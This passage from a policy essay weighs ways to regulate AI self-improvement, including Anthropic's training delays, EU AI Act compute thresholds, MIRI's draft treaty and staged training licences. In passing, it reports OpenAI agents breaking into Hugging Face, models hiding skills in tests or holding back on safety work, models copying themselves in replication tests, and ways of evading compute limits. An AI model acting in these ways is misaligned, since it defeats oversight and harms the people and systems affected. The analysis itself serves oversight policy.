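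Anthropic had passed that point by the summer. Its August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

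Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations usually fail somewhere, and an obvious way this one could fail is a shortage of chips for experiments. But if it is even roughly right, a company that notices a few months late that it has crossed the threshold will have lost much of the time it had to respond.

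### What Amodei has delayed, and what he proposes

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and listed things Anthropic was already doing. Amodei still thinks a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable".

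Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. For the industry as a whole, Amodei, the company's CEO, suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei says the company will extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

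| Measure | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Voluntary, under way | Creation of a model |
| 14-day wait before capability research | Voluntary, experimental | Use inside the company |
| 60- to 90-day wait for much stronger models | Proposed for a law | Use inside the company |
| No general release of new advanced models | Voluntary, under way | Use by customers |

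Of the four, only the pretraining delay postpones the existence of a new ability and protects against theft in the meantime, since nobody can steal a model that the company has not trained. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block a risky training run, which is a form of licensing. A six-week delay is significant because, as Amodei points out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

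The waiting periods begin when training ends, so the model and all its abilities already exist. They prevent the harm that can start earliest, a new model helping to design its successor. In the 134-day schedule, a 14-day wait would run from day 120 to day 134, and the formal tests would finish on the last day. This is better than letting the company use the model for research from day 121, because it would know the result first. But it would have no time to argue about the result or show it to anyone else before the wait ended. A wait of 60 to 90 days would last until day 180 or 210, long enough for outside evaluators to run their own tests and for a regulator to read the results.

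Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. How much it slows development depends on how much work continues in the meantime. Suppose AI assistance has cut the time to produce a generation of models from 120 days to 60. If all work stopped, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, and a 60-day wait would return it to 120. But the company can keep working with its older models and may already have started its next training run, so the true effect would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

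Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research aims at improving capabilities. Much of the work on a training pipeline serves both safety and capability, and using a model during the two-week waiting period to make the company's software more reliable would probably speed up development of the next generation too.

### Regulating the activity instead

Anthropic's threshold, the waiting period and Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement all suggest that a law could restrict letting models improve themselves, rather than ban models that are able to.

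The main advantage is that an inspector can watch research as it happens. Anthropic already plans to log all critical development work. Embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with access like an employee's, could read those logs. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, citing the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and has since begun working with some evaluators. A company could also comply immediately by no longer assigning research to AI.

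An activity rule is also less vulnerable to the elicitation gap. If a model conceals a skill in tests but uses it in the laboratory, the skill will show up in the laboratory's results. A model that holds back everywhere, as Astra did on some safety work, is not accelerating anything yet, and if it started to later, the inspector would still be there.

AI takes over research gradually, so there is no obvious moment at which people stop directing it. A programmer first lets a model finish lines of code, then write whole functions, then run experiments overnight and summarise them in the morning. People are still formally in charge at each stage. Models are also taking on research tasks beyond coding. Noahpinion cites an Anthropic project in which AI models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, against 23%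 for two human researchers.

In a simple model of why the share matters, AI does its part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed.

| Share of the work that AI does | How much faster research goes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's threshold corresponds to AI doing half of the work, and OpenAI's Critical level to 80%. Later steps in automation speed up research much more than early ones, so a rule triggered only by an obvious effect would start when each further step was most dangerous. The model leaves out the chips and time that experiments need, so real speed-ups would be smaller, especially at the bottom of the table.

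Nobody can read the share directly from a log, either. Lines of code are the easiest measure to count and probably the most misleading. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, has tried to work out what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies about its research. If coding took up half of a researcher's day and the rest of the job was no faster, instant coding would only double the amount of research. Much of the extra code might also never be useful.

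According to Anthropic's filings, the company missed one acceleration until it was over, even though it had better access to its own logs than any inspector will have. That counts against any rule based on a measured speed-up. It does not count against a rule on particular practices, such as letting AI choose and launch large experiments that nobody has reviewed, because a log would show this on the day it happened. Companies would respond by having somebody click "approve", so the rule would need to define review to require more than that, perhaps by limiting how much work one person may approve in a day.

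An activity rule also leaves the capable model in existence, and its weights can be stolen. A thief, or a rival company in a country without the rule, could let the model do research that its developer may not let it do, so an activity rule works best together with some limit on creation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic expressed a similar view in October, when it wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research.

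### Monitoring first, or limits now

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would start by gathering information. It has three parts, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would track how far AI systems are developing their successors on their own. Its evaluators could request a company's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. Federal tests before a model's release would also have to cover its ability to do AI research.

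Of these, the request for internal figures is the most useful because it concerns an activity already under way. It would cover models that the company never releases, and work completed without human review is close to what a future limit would have to measure. The test before release would come too late, because any banned capability would already exist by then.

The bill has other weaknesses. According to its sponsors' description, evaluators could request figures as part of testing agreements between the government and the companies, so a company without an agreement might not have to provide any. The bill would not limit self-improvement or require anyone to stop, whatever the figures showed. In its favour, it could pass with support from both parties, and it would start collecting the figures a legislature would need to set a sensible limit later. The legislature would need several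 years of figures, though, and it does not have that long if Cotra's extrapolation is anywhere near right.

*We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, was a response in September to the 21 leaders' call for control of frontier AI. Brakel asked governments to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. He also called for more investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. In November, the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026).

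Brakel's wording is easier to enforce than a ban on self-improving systems because it concerns how AI is used. The word "immediately" also fits the evidence, since companies are already doing what he wants limited. But he does not define the use he means. A broad definition would include an engineer asking a chatbot to fix a bug in a training script, and no company would comply. A narrower limit could start with a category in Anthropic's current policy, which requires the company's risk reports to cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A government could require companies to get permission before starting such a deployment, and check their logs for compliance.

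## Planned computing power as an early trigger: the EU AI Act and MIRI's draft treaty

A limit on creating models, rather than on using them, has to rely on something the developer knows before training starts. The best candidate is the amount of computing power the developer plans to use.

The European Union already uses this figure to decide which developers must report to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would use the figure to decide which training runs are allowed. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting frontier AI development. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher limit for the same purpose.

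### Working out the size of a run

A developer can estimate a run's total computation by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the share. For 100,000 chips running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the sum is:

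100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The company knows the number of chips and the length of the run months ahead, because it has to pay for the chips and the electricity. The share is the least certain figure. If it were 30% or 50%, the total would be 2.3 or 3.9 × 10^26, which would not move it across any threshold set by the EU, MIRI or Aguirre.

| Line | What happens there | When the example run passes it |
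|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring | After 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's draft bans further training of older models | After 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft bans all training | After 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes systemic risk | After 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | Never (it would take 289 days) |

Forecasts of ability rarely leave such a wide margin, since this run is 30 times over the EU's line and 300 times over MIRI's.

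### What the EU has to be told

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that it expects them to estimate the total before starting the large pretraining run, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its actual use. The guidelines are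 not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

This improves on a test at the end of training, but the two-week deadline can fall after the run has passed the threshold. If the company in the example made its estimate on the morning it started the run, it would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and could lawfully wait until day 14 to notify the Commission. A company that commits its chips six months ahead should give six months' notice.

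The notice must give the estimated computing power, to two significant figures, and explain how the company worked it out. It doesn't have to describe what the model will be able to do unless the company wants to argue that its model does not belong in the category. In that case, the European Commission expects evidence of the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", which can include benchmark scores forecast from smaller models.

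So the only companies that file a forecast are those arguing that their model will be weak, and they have the strongest reason to forecast low. The Commission limits the effect of low forecasts fairly well. The company bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot escape the category by promising safeguards. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the company has to notify it again. But the Commission learns nothing about the expected abilities of the models it should worry about most, because their developers have no reason to contest the classification.

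### Models that never go on sale

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer becomes a "provider" with duties under the Act only when it supplies a model on the EU market.

The exemption does little harm for a model the company intends to sell, since the guidelines call for notice before training anyway. It matters for a model the company plans to keep for internal use, such as one that designs its successors or the OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

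The guidelines close part of this gap. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as a single model, with a lifecycle that begins when that run starts. The guidelines therefore cover an internal version that shares its pretraining with a product on sale, but probably not one that has its own pretraining run and never leaves the company.

### The Code of Practice

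The Act's duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns them into specific steps. Companies can sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. The Code's safety chapter is the closest thing now in operation to the combination of forecasts and checkpoint tests that a preventive ban would need.

Signatories define tiers of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and signatories must explain their assumptions. During development, they run quick tests at trigger points chosen beforehand, such as a certain amount of training computation or a stage of development, and they carry out a fuller assessment before release. They leave a safety margin when judging risks, and commit to continue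 developing a model only if the risk is acceptable.

On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's current policy, which has no tests tied to a point in the training run. But the company chooses the tiers, the trigger points and the margin, and then decides whether it has stayed within them. The estimate is also a date for the company as a whole, not a prediction for the run it is about to start. A firm could honestly expect to reach the next tier in 2028, start a run in 2027 that reaches it early, and comply with the Code at every step until a test came back positive.

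### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, which seems few for the companies it has to monitor.

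Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties.

Since then, attention has centred on the July incidents. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement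 test over lab incidents* (2026) a month later. By 24 November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

So far, then, the Commission has asked questions. It has not publicly ordered anybody to change a model, let alone a training run.

### Does notice become a power to stop?

The EU AI Act's notification requirement does not directly prevent a company from training a model. Article 52, which sets out the procedure, has no approval step, so a company may start training the same day it notifies the Commission.

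Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company comply with its general duties, such as documentation, or reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the company restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Regnier threatened this last kind of measure, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the most extreme case. It is of no use against a model that is still in training, because the model is not yet on the market.

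The second measure is more promising. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of pretraining and expects companies to reduce risks throughout it, so a lawyer could argue that pausing a run reduces risk. But the Commission can make the request only after an evaluation, which requires a model to test. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test models through a programming interface or with access to source code, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can do this before release. The Commission could therefore plausibly halt a run only after testing a worrying checkpoint. If that checkpoint already has the ability the Commission is worried about, halting the run would come too late, just as a capability ban would.

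Notification still helps, because an office that knows on day 0 that a very large run is starting can book its experts, ask which trigger points the company has chosen, and have its tests ready for the first checkpoint. A fairly small amendment would let the Commission suspend a notified run while it examined the company's forecast.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would create a power the EU lacks, to stop a training run before it starts. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would need none. To get approval, the developer's government would submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing.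 They would also check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could then ask for checkpoints and order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities.

To stop people from training in secret, the draft would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

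Scher and colleagues presented the proposal at a conference in 2026 as an example of what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. The draft bans superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could enforce that clause in time, so the draft relies on its limits on computation and treats any unauthorised run above them as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids the Sanders bill's problem of proving what a developer intended.

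In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. MIRI's draft treaty could not remove these models, so it would try to limit how much people improve them. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might try several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP in a row. Inspectors would have to approve each run and might notice the pattern.

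### Why the lines are so low

Nobody has shown that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so MIRI's draft treaty would have banned models that people were already using without disaster.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. They also don't know how large a training run would have to be to produce something catastrophic. They set the limit low, at the risk of ruling out some useful models, because setting it too high might be fatal, and they left room for better algorithms. They point out that arms control agreements have done similar things, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits that forced navies to scrap ships they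 already had.

Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous size is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^29. On the day the treaty took effect, a line at 10^26 would have a one in four chance of permitting a dangerous run, while a line at 10^24 would have none. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the bottom of the dangerous range would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, still just above the 10^24 line.

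The argument is sound if one accepts MIRI's view of the stakes, but that view is its weak point. MIRI's researchers think misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and they regard even a 10% chance as unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk from the next few generations of models at one in 10,000 would choose a higher computing threshold or none, and the calculation about computing power cannot settle that disagreement.

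### Limits on research

A cap on computing power limits AI capabilities only if people don't find ways to get more from the same computing power. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The treaty's technical body would classify each line of work as banned or as allowed under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

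Verification would rely on inspectors, who would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

MIRI admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and its plan would take away a good deal of scientific freedom. The more immediate problem is that the plan rests on a judgment from August 2025, that the AIs of the time did not obviously seem able to advance the development of superintelligence just by running. MIRI also warned that it is much harder to verify what an existing AI is doing than whether somebody is training a new one. Anthropic has since announced that it has met its own threshold for AI research. A treaty signed today would leave Anthropic's models running in monitored data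 centres, and inspectors who interview human researchers would miss work done by the models. The treaty would need to control the use of existing models much more tightly, or require some of them to be switched off.

### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre's limit on total computation is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. No model had used that much when he chose it. The example run could go ahead, and its owner would need about 320,000 chips to reach the limit in 90 days.

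*Keep the Future Human* also counts computation differently, including everything that goes into an AI's output, from both training and running the model. A second cap limits a system's operating speed to 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. This cap is meant to prevent a runaway, in which a system thinks and improves itself faster than people can follow. The *Appendixes* also call for registration of every run above 10^25 FLOP and for official approval of a safety plan before training systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

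The caps are a backstop against superintelligence and little else. Keep the Future Human concedes that a computing limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low, and relies on legal liability and safety rules to do so. The caps would have had little effect on the industry when the paper proposed them, which presumably makes them easier to agree on. They also rest on the assumption that no system trained with less than 10^27 operations can run away, which has no more evidence behind it than MIRI's assumption that one might.

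### How good a stand-in is computing power?

Scaling laws show that computing power predicts a model's average performance well for a given method. But it is an unreliable stand-in for a banned ability in two ways.

A trigger based on planned computing power blocks harmless runs. Had MIRI's limit been in force from the start, it would have stopped all of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none of them has caused a catastrophe. MIRI could fairly answer that a safety limit always has this record until the first harmful run. The limit would also block large models with narrow skills. The EU's guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, and exclude them from the rules for general-purpose models. MIRI's draft would leave its technical body to exempt such models case by case.

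A computing threshold also misses models that have the banned ability, as estimates for self-replicating models show. The European Commission takes 10^23 FLOP as typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and notes that computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. By that rule, the Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters that copied itself to a supplied machine in Pan and colleagues' tests would have taken roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, which broke into machines and copied itself onwards in Palisade's tests, would have taken about 2.7 × 10^24. These figures are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how much training data they used. Both are only just above the level MIRI would ban and well below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a law that used the EU's figure to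 keep out models able to copy themselves would have allowed both models.

Developers can also get around a limit on training without any secret research.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and picks up much of its ability for a fraction of the computation. The EU counts the larger model's computing power as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and Aguirre would do the same. This works when one company owns both models, but it is much harder to apply when a developer buys access to a rival's model, collects a few million answers and trains on them. MIRI's inspectors might spot this because they would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. But the treaty would leave existing large models available for distillation, and nobody would inspect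 training runs below that threshold.

Developers can also use computing power after training, by letting a model reason for longer or having many copies work together. In one day, the 100,000 chips in the example would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than three times what MIRI's draft would allow for training a model. The draft would require monitoring to make sure those chips were not training anything, but would otherwise allow them to run existing models.

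| Way around a training limit | EU | MIRI's draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Commission can change the threshold | Bans the research and can lower the line | Agency can lower the cap |
| Distillation | Counts the original model | Inspectors see the data above 10^22 FLOP | Counts the teacher model |
| Heavy use after training | No cap | Monitoring, but no cap | Speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second |

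Finally, computing power cannot distinguish between models of the same size that behave differently, such as OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Algorithms that keep improving

The most serious objection to any fixed computing threshold is that it weakens every year. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Keep the Future Human cites a slightly lower factor of 2.5 for image recognition. Progress can also come in jumps. In the 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own, nearly two years' progress at once.

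Both rates predate the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic. If algorithms also improved twice as fast, the yearly factor would be nine instead of three. METR measured progress on tasks, not training efficiency, so nine is only a guess at the upper end.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until a run of 10^24 FLOP does what 10^25 does now | Until it does what 10^27 does now |
|---|---|---|
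| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 9 times | 1 year | 3.1 years |

The last column also shows how long it would take for MIRI's threshold to permit what Aguirre's cap permits today. At the faster rate, it would take about three years, although the two limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

Supporters of these limits reply that governments can lower them, and all three schemes allow this. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. To keep up with threefold progress a year, the two countries would have to halve the threshold about every eight months, or every four at the faster rate. Each cut would make some company's planned training run illegal, and either country could refuse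 it.

The EU's threshold might even move in the wrong direction for a ban on replication or self-improvement. The Act defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. A rising threshold makes sense for limiting the rules to a handful of leading companies, but a model that can copy itself is no safer once the leading models can do much more.

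A falling threshold also becomes harder to enforce over time. At threefold progress a year, the 10^24 threshold would have to drop to 10^22 in about four years. By then, anybody with 16 H100 chips, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, could exceed it in a week. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult and that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, so they think limits on research are unavoidable. A government that limits computation but not research would therefore gain a few years at most.

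Deciding when to move the threshold also requires evidence other than computing power. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and adjust the thresholds based on the results. These evaluations are capability tests on finished models and have the usual faults of such tests, but the models are much smaller than the largest anyone could build. If a permitted model trained with 10^23 FLOP copied itself in a test, the result would come too late to prevent its training, but the technical body could still lower the threshold before anyone trained a model with ten times as much computing power.

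## Licensing training runs: the Human Control Over AI Act

A government can use a computing threshold to decide which companies need permission to train, instead of using it as a ban, and require each one to explain why its planned run is safe enough to start. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the United States to do this. He gave CNBC a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026, and *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes its main parts.

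The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license both their training and their deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report directly to the agency. The agency would also regulate advanced chips and set standards for test environments, kill switches and air gaps (physical separation from other networks). Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

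By early December there was no sign that Khanna had introduced the bill or published its text. His campaign continues, and IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) describes him making that case to a "shadow hearing" on AI and cyber risks from US-China competition. With so little of this Congress left, the next one is the realistic target.

The missing text matters because the summary is ambiguous. It refers to models that improve themselves and to an agency approving "the activity", which suggests a rule on conduct that an auditor inside the company could check. If the final text instead covers models "capable of" improving themselves, the ban will have the same timing problem as Casar's. The training licence would help either way, because the company would have to apply before anybody knows what the model can do.

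The criminal penalties also mostly avoid the timing problem, because they punish deliberate acts. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. But evaluators also switch off safeguards on purpose, as they did in the July tests, so the bill would need an exception for authorised tests. The penalties in the summary also don't cover training without a licence, which is the offence the agency would most need to deter. (Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. It is hard to see whom this would deter.)

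### From notification to permission

Proposals to license AI development predate the bill. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale and be able to take the licence away. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced models. Developers would have had to maintain programmes for risk management and pre-deployment testing. Congress enacted neither proposal. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations but did not require a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

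In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Belfield describes how a government could move gradually from notification to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs above a computing threshold. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually the regulator would approve individual runs in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would refuse a run without assurance that its risks were low enough.

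Belfield thinks this would add little work, because companies already plan and check such expensive runs carefully. This is probably true of the risk assessment. Requiring approval is a bigger change, though, because when the evidence is unclear, the regulator's doubts would stop the run from starting. If the regulator only received an assessment, the run could go ahead despite those doubts.

Belfield suggests letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate the huge number of chips a frontier run needs, which would give them a reason to cooperate. If a company broke its licence, the agency could withdraw this permission without having to close the company.

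### What an applicant could show before the model exists

Before training starts, no applicant can prove that its model will lack a banned ability. It can provide a good deal of evidence about things that already exist, such as its buildings, staff, smaller models and record on earlier runs. Belfield expects an application to contain evidence of the model's expected abilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. To prevent banned abilities, a licence also needs a rule for when training must stop.

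**Expected abilities.** The company forecasts the model's scores on the agency's tests and states the likely error. It can fit the forecast to small models, and it should report how its earlier forecasts turned out. The best available forecasting method had a median error of about 4 points on maths problems and would have to be adapted for a ban on self-replication, so the agency should at first treat the stated error as a minimum.

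An inspector can check a developer's security almost completely before training starts. Belfield uses five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company met the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or the levels designed to resist the best state hackers. If the agency required a particular level, it could send people to try to break in, and if the company failed that test, the agency would have a reason to refuse the licence regardless of the forecast.

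**Test plan.** The company lists the tests, their dates and who will run them. Because of the July incidents, it should also state how it will contain the models during tests, who will read the monitoring alerts, and who may restart a test after something goes wrong.

The company sets a **stopping rule** by naming the test results at which it will stop training. These fall below the legal limit by a safety buffer like the one worked out for Anthropic's thresholds. Agreeing on the rule is much easier before training than after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and a competitor has just released something better.

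With these parts, the company only has to claim in its safety case that the model will probably stay below the limit, that the company will notice and stop if it doesn't, and that nobody will steal or misuse the checkpoints meanwhile. It doesn't have to claim that the model will be harmless. If the chance of crossing the limit is 10% and the tests would miss one crossing in five, the chance of crossing it unnoticed is 2%. An agency that wanted 1% could ask for a smaller run or better tests, and better tests would usually cost less.

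### A licence in stages

The agency can release computing time in stages instead of approving the whole run at once. Suppose a company applies for the run described earlier, with 100,000 chips pretraining a model for 90 days and using about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, followed by 30 days of post-training. The law bans any model that succeeds in more than half its attempts at a fixed replication test, and the company's rule is to stop at 20%.

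| Stage | What the agency releases | Test before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining up to 10^26 FLOP (to day 29) | Two-week test of the day 15 checkpoint |
| 2 | Pretraining up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP (to day 90) | Two-week test of the day 76 checkpoint |
| 3 | 10 days of post-training | Three-day test while training is paused |
| 4 | 10 more days of post-training | Three-day test while training is paused |
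| 5 | The last 10 days of post-training | Two-week test before anybody uses the model |

In pretraining, the company keeps working during each test, and the result arrives just as its allowance runs out. The result describes the model as it was two weeks earlier. This matters little in stage 2, because the run's total computation grows by only 18% between day 76 and day 90. In post-training, two weeks is nearly half the work, so the company has to pause. The two pauses delay the final result by six days, from day 134 to day 140, and cost $18 million at the earlier figure of $3 million per idle day.

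A model that has only been pretrained is bad at operating a computer, so it would pass almost any replication test. Testers therefore have to briefly post-train each pretraining checkpoint first, to see what it could become capable of.

The licence works best when the forecast is wrong and the model's ability grows steadily. If the company forecast a 5% success rate at the end of pretraining but the day 76 checkpoint reaches 25%, the agency withholds approval for stage 3 and the company never builds the banned model. The company will have spent about $300 million on a model it can lawfully use but that is less useful than planned. If the day 15 checkpoint had shown the problem, the company would have spent just under $100 million.

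Suppose that the day 76 result is a reassuring 10%, and the model crosses the legal limit on day 100, as in the earlier schedule. Day 100 is the end of stage 3, so the company finds out on day 103, after three days in breach instead of 34. During those three days, nobody is using the model and training has stopped. The licence does not prevent the breach but leaves very little time for harm.

Releasing computing time in stages would also let the agency require the company to report, before each release, any case in which a model went beyond its permissions. An auditor who asked about such cases in June would have had a fair chance of hearing about OpenAI's May incident.

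Sudden jumps in ability are harder to deal with. If replication ability rose within a single stage as much as it did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Air and colleagues' tests, the model would score below the stopping threshold on one test and far above the legal limit on the next. Shorter stages would reduce the time the model spends above the limit, but each added stage would mean another pause in training.

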